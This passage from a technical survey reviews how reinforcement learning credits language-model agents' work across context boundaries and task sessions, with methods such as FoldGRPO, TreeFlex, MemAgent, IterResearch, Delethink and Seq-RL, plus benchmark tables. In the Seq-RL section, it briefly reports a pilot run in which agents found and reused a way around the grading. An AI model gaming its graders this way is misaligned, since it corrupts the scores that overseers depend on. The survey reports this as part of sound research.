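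When both were trained with plain GRPO, folding beat summaries by 4.0 points on the research questions and 1.4 on coding. These leads amount to six questions and seven issues, so they are only slight evidence that a branch is a better place for the boundary. The penalties added another 5.3 and 1.6 points. FoldGRPO beat the trained agent with one 327,000-token context by 8.0 points on research, but by only three issues out of 500 on coding. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, is accordingly more cautious. It describes the agent, whose training method is now called FoldPO, as matching the baselines with up to ten times less active context, and as clearly beating only models limited to the same context size.

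Training on the final score alone helped the model solve more tasks but did not teach it to fold well. On BrowseComp-Plus, plain GRPO raised accuracy by 14.7 points, but the main thread grew from about 12,200 to 22,300 tokens, and the share of attempts that finished within the context limit fell from 80.6% to 73.8%. With FoldGRPO, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens, and 93.5% of attempts finished. On SWE-bench, the finishing rate fell from 78.1% to 61.2% with plain GRPO and rose to 96.2% with FoldGRPO, which also raised the share of branches that kept to their subtask from 47.3% to 75.4%. Training with a shared reward was evidently a poor way to teach the model to divide the work, much as it was for summary writing in SuffiCE's experiments.

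Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent on requests that combined up to 50 easy questions. The agent used an average of 32.6 branches on the largest requests, although it had trained with at most ten. Running branches in parallel made little difference to its score on BrowseComp-Plus. The parallel version scored 61.3% and read 110 web pages instead of 80.

### Going back to an earlier state

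*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) saves the state at the end of each stretch of work so that the agent can return to it, whereas a folded branch is no longer available once it has reported its result. Each saved state has a short summary, called a card. One model alternates between two roles. As *Reflection*, it reads the task and all the cards, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction. As *Execution*, it continues from that state until it saves a new one or proposes a solution, which Reflection then approves or passes over.

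On coding tasks, the program restores the repository along with the original text that led to the chosen state. If one fix for the TypeError turns out to be wrong, Reflection can return to the point where the agent had reproduced the bug, with the bad edit undone. On research tasks, the program restores only the cards along the path, because the agent can fetch the documents again.

The whole search gets one final score, and each piece of text enters the update once, in the context where the model wrote it. Instructions get credit as Reflection's output and cards as Execution's, and each role reads the other's text as fixed input. Because the score is shared, a successful search also rewards the work in branches that the agent abandoned, unless a penalty applies, such as FoldGRPO's penalties for failed calls and, on research tasks, for leaving the assigned subtask.

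Li, Cheng and colleagues compared TreeFlex with their own runs of context folding at the same 32,000-token limit. They used a 4-billion-parameter model for research and a 9-billion-parameter model for coding.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, before → after training | SWE-bench Verified, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 36.2% → 41.5% | not tested |
| Context folding | 33.1% → 42.8% | 31.7% → 43.3% |
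| Context folding, new prompt | not tested | 49.5% → 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% → 48.8% | 51.1% → 54.9% |

On research tasks, folding improved more with training than either alternative did, but it finished only 1.3 points above the single context. It led by 17.4 points in the original experiment with the 36-billion-parameter model. Small models may not fold well enough to benefit much.

The coding results are weaker evidence about folding than they appear, because the untrained 9-billion-parameter model hardly folded. With the original prompt, it opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 attempts, and 96% of attempts ended at the context limit. Prompting it to delegate the repair in small steps raised its score from 31.7% to 49.5%, almost level with TreeFlex.

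Training then lowered that score to 45.2%. The training reward was given only if the main agent called the tool that declares the task finished, but the test graded the final code whether or not the agent had called it. The share of attempts that solved the issue and declared it finished rose from 31.5% to 40.8%, but the share that solved it without declaring it finished fell by more, from 18.1% to 4.4%. TreeFlex's final lead of 9.7 points therefore partly reflects how the researchers scored the other agent in training.

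TreeFlex is also slower, taking 29.3 minutes per attempt on SWE-bench compared with 6.4 for context folding with the original prompt. But extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference on research tasks. A single TreeFlex attempt, with about 30 searches and page reads, was right 48.8% of the time, while a majority vote over five single-context attempts, with 27 searches and reads in total, was right 44.0% of the time. Each training configuration ran only once, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

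### An orchestrator with fixed sub-agents

An orchestrator that splits a task among sub-agents resembles the main thread in context folding. The main differences are that the sub-agents can run at the same time and usually start with only their instructions. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model for this role with a method called PARL (Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning), in which creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the orchestrator can take. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for one task. It identifies no other industrial system whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

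The sub-agents' weights stay fixed during this training, so only the orchestrator learns from the reward. The update changes how it divides the work among sub-agents, what instructions it writes and how it uses their reports. A sub-agent's text counts as an observation, like the result of a web search, so the update doesn't make it more or less probable.

The sub-agents are fixed, like the successor in the two-note example, so a better result can't come from sub-agents learning to read the instructions better. The orchestrator can still lose credit for a good instruction when a sub-agent happens to fail.

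Under this arrangement, the sub-agents also can't learn to write more useful reports, just as the fixed summarizer in Wu and colleagues' ReSum couldn't improve its summaries. This training also gives a sub-agent no reason to value what happens to its work, since none of the reward is applied to its text. Context folding uses the same weights to write the instructions and the reports, so it trains both skills.

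### Memories rewritten at every step

Several methods from 2025 put a context boundary after every step. At each boundary, the agent rewrites its short memory and loses nearly everything else in its context.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to read documents much longer than its context window. The model receives 5,000 tokens of the document at a time, together with the question and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. It writes a new memory, which replaces the old one, and then gets the next piece. After the last piece, it answers from the question and the memory alone.

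Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The program scores the final answer and gives every earlier rewrite in the same attempt the same advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,j,t}=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

The index $j$ counts the steps of the attempt. It doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the first memory gets as much credit as the answer.

In the TypeError case, the first instance found and patched the fault as well as writing a note, so some of its reward could be for its own work. In MemAgent, every instance except the last only writes a note, so its entire reward depends on a later instance's answer. Even that doesn't show whether an instance values its successors' results or only follows the instruction to write a useful memory.

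Yu and colleagues trained two models with an 8,000-token window on documents of about 60,000 tokens, then tested them on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens.

| Document length | MemAgent 14B | Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B-1M, no memory |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 tokens | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| 112,000 tokens | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| 896,000 tokens | 75.8% | 0% |
| 3.5 million tokens | 71.1% | not tested |

The longest documents need about 700 rewrites. If each rewrite were equally likely to lose the answer, the drop from 82.0% to 71.1% would correspond to losing about one answer in 5,000 per rewrite. The comparison with Qwen doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the Qwen model also differed in having no memory. Credit assignment is also easy in this task because the next piece of the document is the same whatever the model writes, whereas a coding agent's notes influence which files its successor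 opens and changes.

### Memory and reasoning in one text

In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses its own searches. At each turn it writes an *internal state*, containing its reasoning and the information it will keep, and then a search query or an answer. Once the agent has written a new state, the program removes the previous turn. The program also has to tell the agent how many turns it has left, because the agent can no longer see how many it has used.

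Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and rewarded only correct final answers. For the update, the program joins the whole attempt into one long text. A mask hides from each token everything that had already left the context when the model wrote it, so the program calculates the token's probability from the context the model had at the time. Since the turns stay joined, the program can calculate advantages across all of them and doesn't need a correction like CompactionRL's for the distance to the reward. The researchers mention no discount for longer attempts. The credit an early state gets depends on the critic's estimates and on $\lambda$.

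The training tasks each combined two questions, and the tests combined up to 16.

| Average number of correct answers | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7B | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| Untrained 7B model with the same memory | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Untrained 14B model with full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |

On tasks with 16 questions, MEM1 answered about five times as many as the untrained model with the same memory. Its largest context was about 1,000 tokens, compared with 3,800 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Its memory stayed small as the tasks grew, but it answered only about two questions whether the task contained eight or 16. The harder tasks had a limit of 20 turns, which left little more than one search per question.

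### A discount on early reports

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to web research. In each round, the agent reads the question, its current report and the result of its last action. It then thinks, rewrites the report and takes the next action. The newest result stays verbatim for one round, so the agent can read it before deciding what to keep.

Unlike MemAgent, IterResearch pays less for rounds further from the end. If an attempt gives its final answer in round $T$ and earns $R_T$, then round $t$ gets

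$$r_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R_T,\qquad \gamma=0.995$$

Training allows at most 32 rounds, so discounting reduces the first report's reward by at most about 14%. Unlike CompactionRL's $\lambda$, this $\gamma$ is a true discount, so the first report receives a larger reward if a correct answer comes after five rounds than if it comes after 20.

The program then compares each round's reward with those of all other rounds in all attempts at the question. When every attempt succeeds, ordinary GRPO has nothing to learn from, but here the small differences in discount become the whole signal. Suppose there are just two attempts, both correct, one with five rounds and one with 20:

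| Round | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the short attempt | 0.980 | +0.66 |
| First round of the long attempt | 0.909 | −1.81 |
| Last round of either attempt | 1.000 | +1.35 |

The first 12 reports of the long attempt get negative advantages, although they led to a correct answer. Much of this penalty cancels out over many attempts, since any other report written at the same point would have had a similar discount. The part that remains favors reports that let the agent finish sooner.

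The discount had little effect. Compared with the same training without it, attempts took 18.0 rounds instead of 19.1, and average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1% instead of 48.3%. On BrowseComp, the version without the discount did slightly better. Training only on imitation of good examples had already reached 45.5%, so reinforcement learning added only about three or four points, with or without the discount. The repeated rewriting seems to have mattered more. An agent trained on the same data that kept its full history averaged 36.5%, even though its window held 64,000 tokens and IterResearch's held only 40,000.

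Chen and colleagues also let the trained agent run for up to 2,048 rounds. They report in the abstract that BrowseComp accuracy rose from 3.5% with two rounds to 42.5% with 2,048, but in describing the experiment, which used 200 of the questions, they give 5.5% and 50.1%. In both cases, the agent benefited from more rounds than the maximum of 32 it had in training, although it used only about 80 on average. If training had also allowed 2,048 rounds, a discount of 0.995 would have left the first report in the longest attempts with less than a ten-thousandth of the reward.

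### Boundaries every few thousand tokens

Delethink puts the boundary at a fixed length, and the model doesn't write a note. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, designed it for mathematical reasoning without tools. The model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. The program then deletes the reasoning except for its first hundred tokens, which may contain a plan, and its last 4,000. The model continues from the question and this remainder for another 4,000 tokens, and the program cuts again. With five chunks, the model can think for 24,000 tokens in total.

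After the first cut, each chunk adds as many new tokens as the program carries over, so apart from the first 100 tokens, any piece of reasoning survives at most one boundary. The model loses an intermediate result unless it writes it down again within the next few thousand tokens. The final answer earns a reward of 1 or 0, and every chunk gets the same GRPO advantage. The 4,000 tokens carried across a boundary count toward the update only in the chunk where the model wrote them.

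Delethink's main benefit is that it reduces computation. In an ordinary long context, the model processes each new token using all the earlier ones, so computation grows roughly with the square of the length. With Delethink, it grows in proportion to the length. For attempts averaging about 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor would take 27 months with a single context and seven months with Delethink. At 24,000 tokens the saving is small, with each training step taking 215 seconds instead of 249.

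On three mathematics competitions, the Delethink model with 24,000 tokens of thinking matched or slightly beat a model trained in one context of that length. With more tokens at test time, the Delethink model kept improving up to about 128,000, while the other model levelled off near its training length. After 150 more training steps with a 96,000-token budget, the Delethink model scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

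Little of the model's ability to continue from one chunk to the next seems to have come from the training. Before any reinforcement learning, it did about as well in 8,000-token chunks as in one context. Two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, kept most of their accuracy in chunks of 16,000 tokens. Models apparently repeat the information they need often enough while reasoning that they can continue from the last few thousand tokens. Crosswords were harder because the model has to keep every word it has found, and the program may delete words that it hasn't repeated.

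The absence of a note also matters for the question of aims, because training can reward a model for downstream results without the model ever reading that anyone will take over its work. Nothing in Delethink's text mentions a boundary or a successor, yet the early chunks earn their reward from an answer several boundaries later. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the model thinks longer in small chunks because it doesn't register how much it has already written.

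*InftyThink+* (2026), a later method for long reasoning, returns to summaries. Its predecessor, InftyThink, trained models by imitation to summarize their reasoning and continue from the summary. InftyThink+ adds reinforcement learning. Writing the summary uses tokens, but it lets the model keep an early result without repeating it in every chunk.

### Where the boundary falls and who pays

The table compares these methods with SUPO and CompactionRL. "Final result" means the score of the complete attempt.

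| Method | Where the boundary falls | What crosses it | Which tokens training changes | Whose result pays for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO, CompactionRL | When the context is nearly full | Task and summary; in CompactionRL also the last two turns | Work and summaries | The last instance's final result |
| Context folding | At the start and end of a subtask | Into the branch, the whole main thread; back to it, one message | Main thread, branches and messages | The main thread's final result, less penalties |
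| TreeFlex | When the agent saves a state or proposes a solution | Cards to Reflection; an instruction and a restored state to Execution | Both roles, including abandoned branches | The final result of the whole search, less penalties |
| Orchestrator with fixed sub-agents | At each delegation and report | Instructions out, reports back | The orchestrator's only | The orchestrator's final result, which depends on the sub-agents |
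| MemAgent | After every 5,000 tokens of a document | Question and rewritten memory | All memories and the answer | The last instance's answer, with no discount |
| MEM1 | After every turn | Question, internal state, latest query and its result | All states, queries and answers | The final answers, through a critic |
| IterResearch | After every round | Question, report, latest action and its result | All thoughts, reports and actions | The final answer, times 0.995 for each round still to come |
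| Delethink | After 8,000 tokens, then every 4,000 | Question, first 100 tokens and last 4,000 tokens of reasoning | All reasoning, once each | The last chunk's answer, with no discount |

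## Rewarding work on one task for the results of later tasks

In the methods described so far, every instance in a relay works on the same task, which is scored when it ends. Deployed agents often go on to another task. Once the tests for the TypeError pass, the user may ask the same agent for a new feature. The agent starts that work with the old conversation, or a summary of it, and with every file it left on the disk. A series of separate tasks with no reset in between is a *session*.

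Each task in a session has its own grader, so the training program can score the TypeError repair as soon as the agent finishes it. Rewarding the repair for the results of later tasks is therefore optional, and the developers must decide how much weight to give this downstream credit. The next task may also be unrelated, in which case helping with it is not part of the current job.

### What carries over

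*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with sessions, in which tasks follow one another without a full reset. It uses tasks from two benchmarks and leaves the tasks and graders unchanged. The first benchmark, GAIA2, gives a personal assistant a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The paper groups 255 GAIA2 tasks into 20 sessions, and everything carries over from one task to the next, including changes the agent made to the phone by mistake. The second, SWE-Bench Pro, is a set of real software issues, which the paper groups into 11 sessions of up to 40 issues each. The code is reset before each issue, but the conversation and the agent's home directory persist.

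Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored on average 1.7 and 0.3 points lower in sessions than on separate tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task, partly because they reused earlier work, but this reuse also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script and its hidden limit carried over into later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The two groups of runs cover different tasks and models, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

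Compaction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the losses. With a context window of a million tokens, which kept nearly the whole session, all three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro than with one of 200,000.

### How Seq-RL works

Froger and colleagues then trained Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B inside sessions, with a method they call Seq-RL (sequential reinforcement learning). The training tasks resemble those in GAIA2. Human annotators wrote 27,000 of them, and the researchers arranged these into 1,600 sequences of up to 50 tasks.

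Running a whole sequence for every training attempt would take too much compute, so the model from before this training works through the start of each sequence once, until the history exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of these histories must also include at least one or two compactions. At the next task boundary, the program saves the conversation, the files and the phone's state, and this history stays frozen. The model failed about three quarters of the tasks in these histories.

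From each saved state, the current model runs eight separate continuations through the next six tasks, in a 128,000-token context window. The update changes the probability of everything the model writes during those six tasks, including any summary it writes when the window fills. The frozen history is used only as fixed input.

Each task gets a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Success makes up 85% of this score, and the rest is partial credit for making the right changes to the phone. The reward for the text written during task $i$ then combines that task's score with the average score of the later ones:

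$$R_i=0.85\,r_i+0.15\cdot\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6}r_j\quad(i<6),\qquad R_6=r_6$$

The reward for a summary written halfway through task 3 is therefore 0.85 times the score on task 3, which the successor still has to finish, plus 0.15 times the average score on tasks 4 to 6.

The program computes the advantage by subtracting a single baseline, the average reward per token over all eight continuations and all six tasks. Text from an easy task therefore tends to have a positive advantage and text from a hard one a negative advantage, whatever the model did. This largely cancels out over many rollouts, but it adds noise that a separate baseline for each task would avoid.

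### When a sacrifice pays

Suppose that in the first of the six tasks the agent can choose between two ways of working. Option X is a quick script that solves the present task, for a score of 1.0, but misleads the agent later, so the other five tasks average 0.4. Option Y is a careful script that leaves less time for the present task. It scores 0.7 now, and the later tasks average 0.9. The rewards are

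$$R_X=0.85\times1.0+0.15\times0.4=0.91$$
$$R_Y=0.85\times0.7+0.15\times0.9=0.73$$

Training favours X, although the six scores add up to 3.0 with X and 5.2 with Y. Y scores 0.3 lower on the present task but 0.5 higher on later ones. If the present task has weight $\beta$ and later tasks have weight $1-\beta$, training favours Y when $0.5(1-\beta)>0.3\beta$, or $\beta<0.625$. Counting all six tasks equally would put a weight of only 0.17 on the first, so training would favour Y.

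At $\beta=0.85$, lowering the present score increases the reward only if the later average rises by more than 5.7 times that drop. Since the later average can't rise by more than 1, lowering the present score by more than about 0.18 never increases the reward.

Downstream credit in Seq-RL therefore matters mostly when two options do about equally well on the present task. Success or failure on the present task changes the reward by at least 0.72. If a complete contacts script raises the later average by 0.2, it adds only 0.03 to the reward, and a signal this small is hard to distinguish from noise.

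Crediting early work for later results can also reward agents for getting around the grading. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded because of a faulty set-up, agents found a way to do this in early tasks and reused it in later ones. This never happened when each task started afresh. In training, a reward like Seq-RL's would credit the first discovery of such a workaround for the later scores it inflated.

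### What Seq-RL achieved

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. All the trained versions used the same 9,600 tasks, none involving software engineering. The figures are success rates in sessions. GAIA2 Search tasks ask for information, and Execution tasks ask for changes to the phone.

| Training | Downstream credit | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
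| Before training | – | 87.9% | 84.4% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks, fresh start | No | 87.9% | 82.1% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | No | 92.1% | 85.1% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks, fresh start | Yes | 90.1% | 85.1% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks after a long history | No | 90.1% | 84.6% | 39.1% |
| Seq-RL: six tasks after a long history | Yes | 92.5% | 86.3% | 42.0% |

Most of the accuracy gain came from training on long histories carried over from earlier tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Seq-RL beat training on single tasks from a fresh start by 17.6 points, and adding only the history gained 16.9 points. The history accounted for 4.2 of the 4.6 points gained on GAIA2 Search and 3.0 of the 4.2 gained on GAIA2 Execution.

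The training scores suggest why. When the model started fresh, its average score on the training tasks rose only from 0.537 to 0.555. When the same tasks came after a long history, the average rose from 0.232 to 0.443, so there was much more to learn from them. The Seq-RL model also kept testing its work late in SWE-Bench Pro sessions, when the untrained model hardly ran any tests. Over whole sessions, the Seq-RL model averaged 2.7 turns of testing per issue, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model.

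Downstream credit itself added 2.4 points on Search, 1.7 on Execution and 2.9 on SWE-Bench Pro. The 95% confidence intervals extend three to six points either side of each score and overlap in all three comparisons. Froger and colleagues call this evidence limited. The average score also levelled off earlier in training without the credit, which suggests a benefit. A small benefit is plausible, but these results don't establish one.

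Without the credit, training on six tasks did slightly worse on all three tests than training on single tasks after the same kind of history, so lengthening the rollout did not improve accuracy by itself. The full method used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than the single-task version with a history. That comparison changes both the number of tasks and the credit, so the reduction could come from either or both. The full method also took more training, about 25,000 GPU-hours instead of 19,000.

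The experiment used only one weight, 0.15, on tasks that an agent can solve separately. Larger weights, or tasks that depend more on each other, could give a different result.

### Heavier weights on later tasks

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) count later tasks as much as the present one. After each task, their model rewrites a short hint, which the program adds to the next task's prompt. The return for each task is the average of its own score and all later scores. In a session of four tasks, a task's own score has a weight of 1/4 in the first task, 1/3 in the second, 1/2 in the third and 1 in the last. Option Y would therefore have the higher return in every task except the last. The hints also receive the later scores as reward, averaged with a small reward for correct format.

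Their test environments make information carried over from earlier tasks valuable. In FrozenLake-Obscure, the agent crosses a grid with holes using four commands, without knowing which direction each command means. The commands keep the same meanings throughout a session. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success on the first task from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The gap between the two grew from 10 to 31 percentage points, which better play on isolated tasks can't easily explain. In a simulated computer terminal, where the tasks in a session had little to do with each other, the agent did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. That fits the small effect of downstream credit in Seq-RL.

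*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses different rewards for solving a task and for writing down skills for later tasks. The model solves three related tasks, from easy to hard, and revises a document of useful skills after each of the first two. The reward for the text that solves a task is that task's score alone, while the reward for each version of the document is the sum of the later scores, discounted by 0.6 per task. The first version therefore gets $0.6\,r_2+0.36\,r_3$ and the second gets $0.6\,r_3$. An agent solving a task has no incentive to choose option Y, because later scores don't count towards its reward for that task. The prompt for the document is consistent with its reward, since it asks for a revision that helps with later tasks in the same family.

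With Qwen3-4B, SkillRise reached 85.9% on the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 79.7% for GRPO. A version that kept the task sequences but had no document ended training about three points below the full method, so about half of the gain over GRPO seems to come from the document. Discounts between 0.3 and 0.7 gave nearly the same results. This is unsurprising with only three tasks, because the discount changes the balance between later tasks only for the first version of the document.

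A model can also prepare for tasks it hasn't seen. In *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a long record piece by piece and stores information before it knows the questions. Separate runs then use each stored memory to answer several questions. The reward for the text that built the memory is the average score of those answers, with no discount for early pieces, plus 0.5 times a reward for valid tool calls. Averaging reduces noise, as it does in ContextPilot.

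Over 13 benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 42.2% without building a memory and 59.7% with one. After training, it averaged 62.6% without a memory and 75.9% with one. The training covered answering as well as storing, so these averages don't show how much the memories improved.

### A bonus for what the next task used

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares different rewards across tasks. Its method, SAGE, trains an agent on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. The agent writes functions in the first task and can call them in the second. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes, so the table also shows how often the agent solved all three tasks in a group.

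| Reward | Single tasks solved | Whole groups solved |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own result | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| Own result, plus 1 for each task if both succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% |
| Own result, plus 1 for successful reuse of a function | 72.0% | 60.7% |

In the last row, the second task gets the bonus if it succeeds using a function from the first. The first task gets the bonus only if it also succeeded.

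The general bonus for joint success made the agent reuse functions less than it did with no bonus. Wang, Yan and colleagues suggest that most successful pairs early in training didn't involve reuse, so the bonus reinforced working without reuse. This is another example of the weakness of shared rewards. Tying the bonus to something the second task used seems to have reduced the problem.

### Repeated attempts at one task

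In cross-episode meta-reinforcement learning, the later task is another attempt at the same task. The aim is to teach a model to explore in early attempts and use what it finds in later ones.

In LaMer, the method from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model gets up to three attempts and writes a reflection after each failure. Each attempt is credited with its own reward, plus 0.6 times the next attempt's reward and 0.36 times the reward of the attempt after that. The next attempt's reward also trains the model to write better reflections.

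*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes MR-Search, which uses no discount. MR-Search can also leave out the scores of attempts set aside for exploration, so that those attempts earn credit only for later answers.

*MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement on the previous one and adds later improvements with a discount $\gamma$. With two attempts, and leaving aside any discount within an attempt, the first earns

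$$r_1+\gamma(r_2-r_1)=(1-\gamma)\,r_1+\gamma\,r_2$$

A higher $\gamma$ thus takes weight away from the first attempt as well as adding it to the second.

Orbit, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), keeps the full transcript of all attempts in context. According to Chen, Shi and colleagues, it adds up the rewards of all attempts and treats the sum as one final outcome. The third attempt therefore gets credit for the first attempt's reward, which it couldn't influence. When they tried this kind of reward on FrozenLake-Obscure, training didn't work.

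| Method and text rewarded | Weight on own result | Weight on later results |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-RL, all text except in the last task | 0.85 | 0.15 in total |
| Connect the Dots, with $n$ tasks left including this one | $1/n$ | $1/n$ each |
| SkillRise, solving | 1 | 0 |
| SkillRise, skill document | 0 | 0.6, then 0.36 |
| Learning to Remember, memory | 0.5 for valid tool calls | 1 on the average answer |
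| SAGE, first task | 1 | Bonus of 1 for successful reuse |
| LaMer, attempts | 1 | 0.6, then 0.36 |
| MR-Search | 1, or 0 when exploring | 1 each |
| MAGE, first of two attempts | $1-\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Orbit | 1 | 1 each, and 1 for earlier attempts |

LaMer's results show a model making the kind of sacrifice that Seq-RL's weights discourage. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, which applies the same underlying training algorithm to single attempts.

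| Success rate | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper, LaMer was 7.9 points behind GiGPO on the first attempt and 19.3 points ahead by the third. With a discount factor of 0.6, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, and LaMer averages 0.60 to GiGPO's 0.54. LaMer would stay ahead with any discount factor above about 0.36. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues got their best MineSweeper results with a factor of 0.9, while 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop. However, all three attempts serve the same request, so the model gave up early success for a better chance at the same goal, rather than to help with someone else's task.

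## What a fresh instance receives and what is lost

The first instance in the TypeError case might not record why its patch failed because it never found out, because it ran out of room in the note, or because it had no incentive to write the explanation down. Rewarding the successor's result directly supplies the missing incentive, and can also teach a model which facts to include when space is limited. It can't add a fact that the writer had no way to discover, although it might teach earlier instances to investigate more.

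*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) gives an example where only the incentive is missing. A cleaning robot can finish its job whether or not it moves a table out of the next robot's path, so a reward for cleaning alone gives it no reason to move the table. The paper's method also counts the next robot's expected reward, treating that robot's behaviour as fixed. With language models, it is harder to tell a missing incentive from missing knowledge, because on real tasks nobody knows exactly what the model writing the summary or handoff had understood.

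### Games with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by using 56 small text games whose rules the experimenter knows but hides from the player. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, and the attempt ends if the player doesn't complete it correctly within three moves. An attempt earns up to five marks, and the fifth mark is the goal, which the player also has to discover.

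Each game has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, so a note that records a winning route is almost useless to the next player. The rules always fit in 300 characters. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% with a 300-character note written by the game's designer.

Liu compared a single agent that makes eight attempts and remembers them all with a chain of eight agents that make one attempt each. An agent in the chain receives only its predecessor's note of up to 300 characters. It uses that note and its own attempt to write the next one. The table gives the average marks of the single agent and the chain over attempts five to eight. The last column shows how much of what the single agent learned was missing in the chain.

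| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Single agent | Designer's note | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

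All six models did worse in the chain, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the loss includes zero. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt, and for the other two, about as well as the single agent on its second or third.

### Changing the agent, compressing once and compressing repeatedly

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the player changes, a 300-character note replaces the record of earlier attempts, and each note builds on the one before it. Liu used two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. In one, each new agent reads the complete record of all earlier attempts and there are no notes. In the other, each agent plays from a 300-character note, but the note's writer can consult the complete record. Liu ran both chains with three models, each on the ten games where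 that model had lost the most.

| Marks lost through | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent reduced performance little or not at all. With GPT-6 Astra, fresh agents given the full record did slightly better than the single agent. Repeated compression accounts for 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of Sol's, but only 40% of Terra's. Terra lost about as much from compressing once as from compressing repeatedly.

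Picking the games with the largest losses exaggerates these numbers, because some of those games will have had unlucky chains. But the main result also holds over all 56 games, where letting the writer consult the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost.

In these controls, the writers with and without the record were the same model, received the same request and had the same 300 characters, so a difference in motive can't explain why one wrote better notes, but the extra evidence can. Sol lost 0.03 marks on games that the single agent solved within two attempts, and 1.01 marks on games that that agent solved only after more than four attempts or never solved. A rule that can only be seen by comparing several attempts is hard to find for an agent that has seen one attempt and a short note.

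### Better instructions didn't help

Liu also had a model check each note against the list of rules. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30% of the rules correctly after the first attempt and 50% after the fifth, then stopped improving. A correct rule was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. At those rates, the share of correct rules would settle at about 56%, close to the observed 50%.

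Asking for a different kind of note made little difference. The table gives Sol's average marks on its ten worst games.

| Request to the writer | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | not tested | not tested |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | not tested |
| Mark what was verified and what remains unexplained | not tested | not tested | 3.49 |
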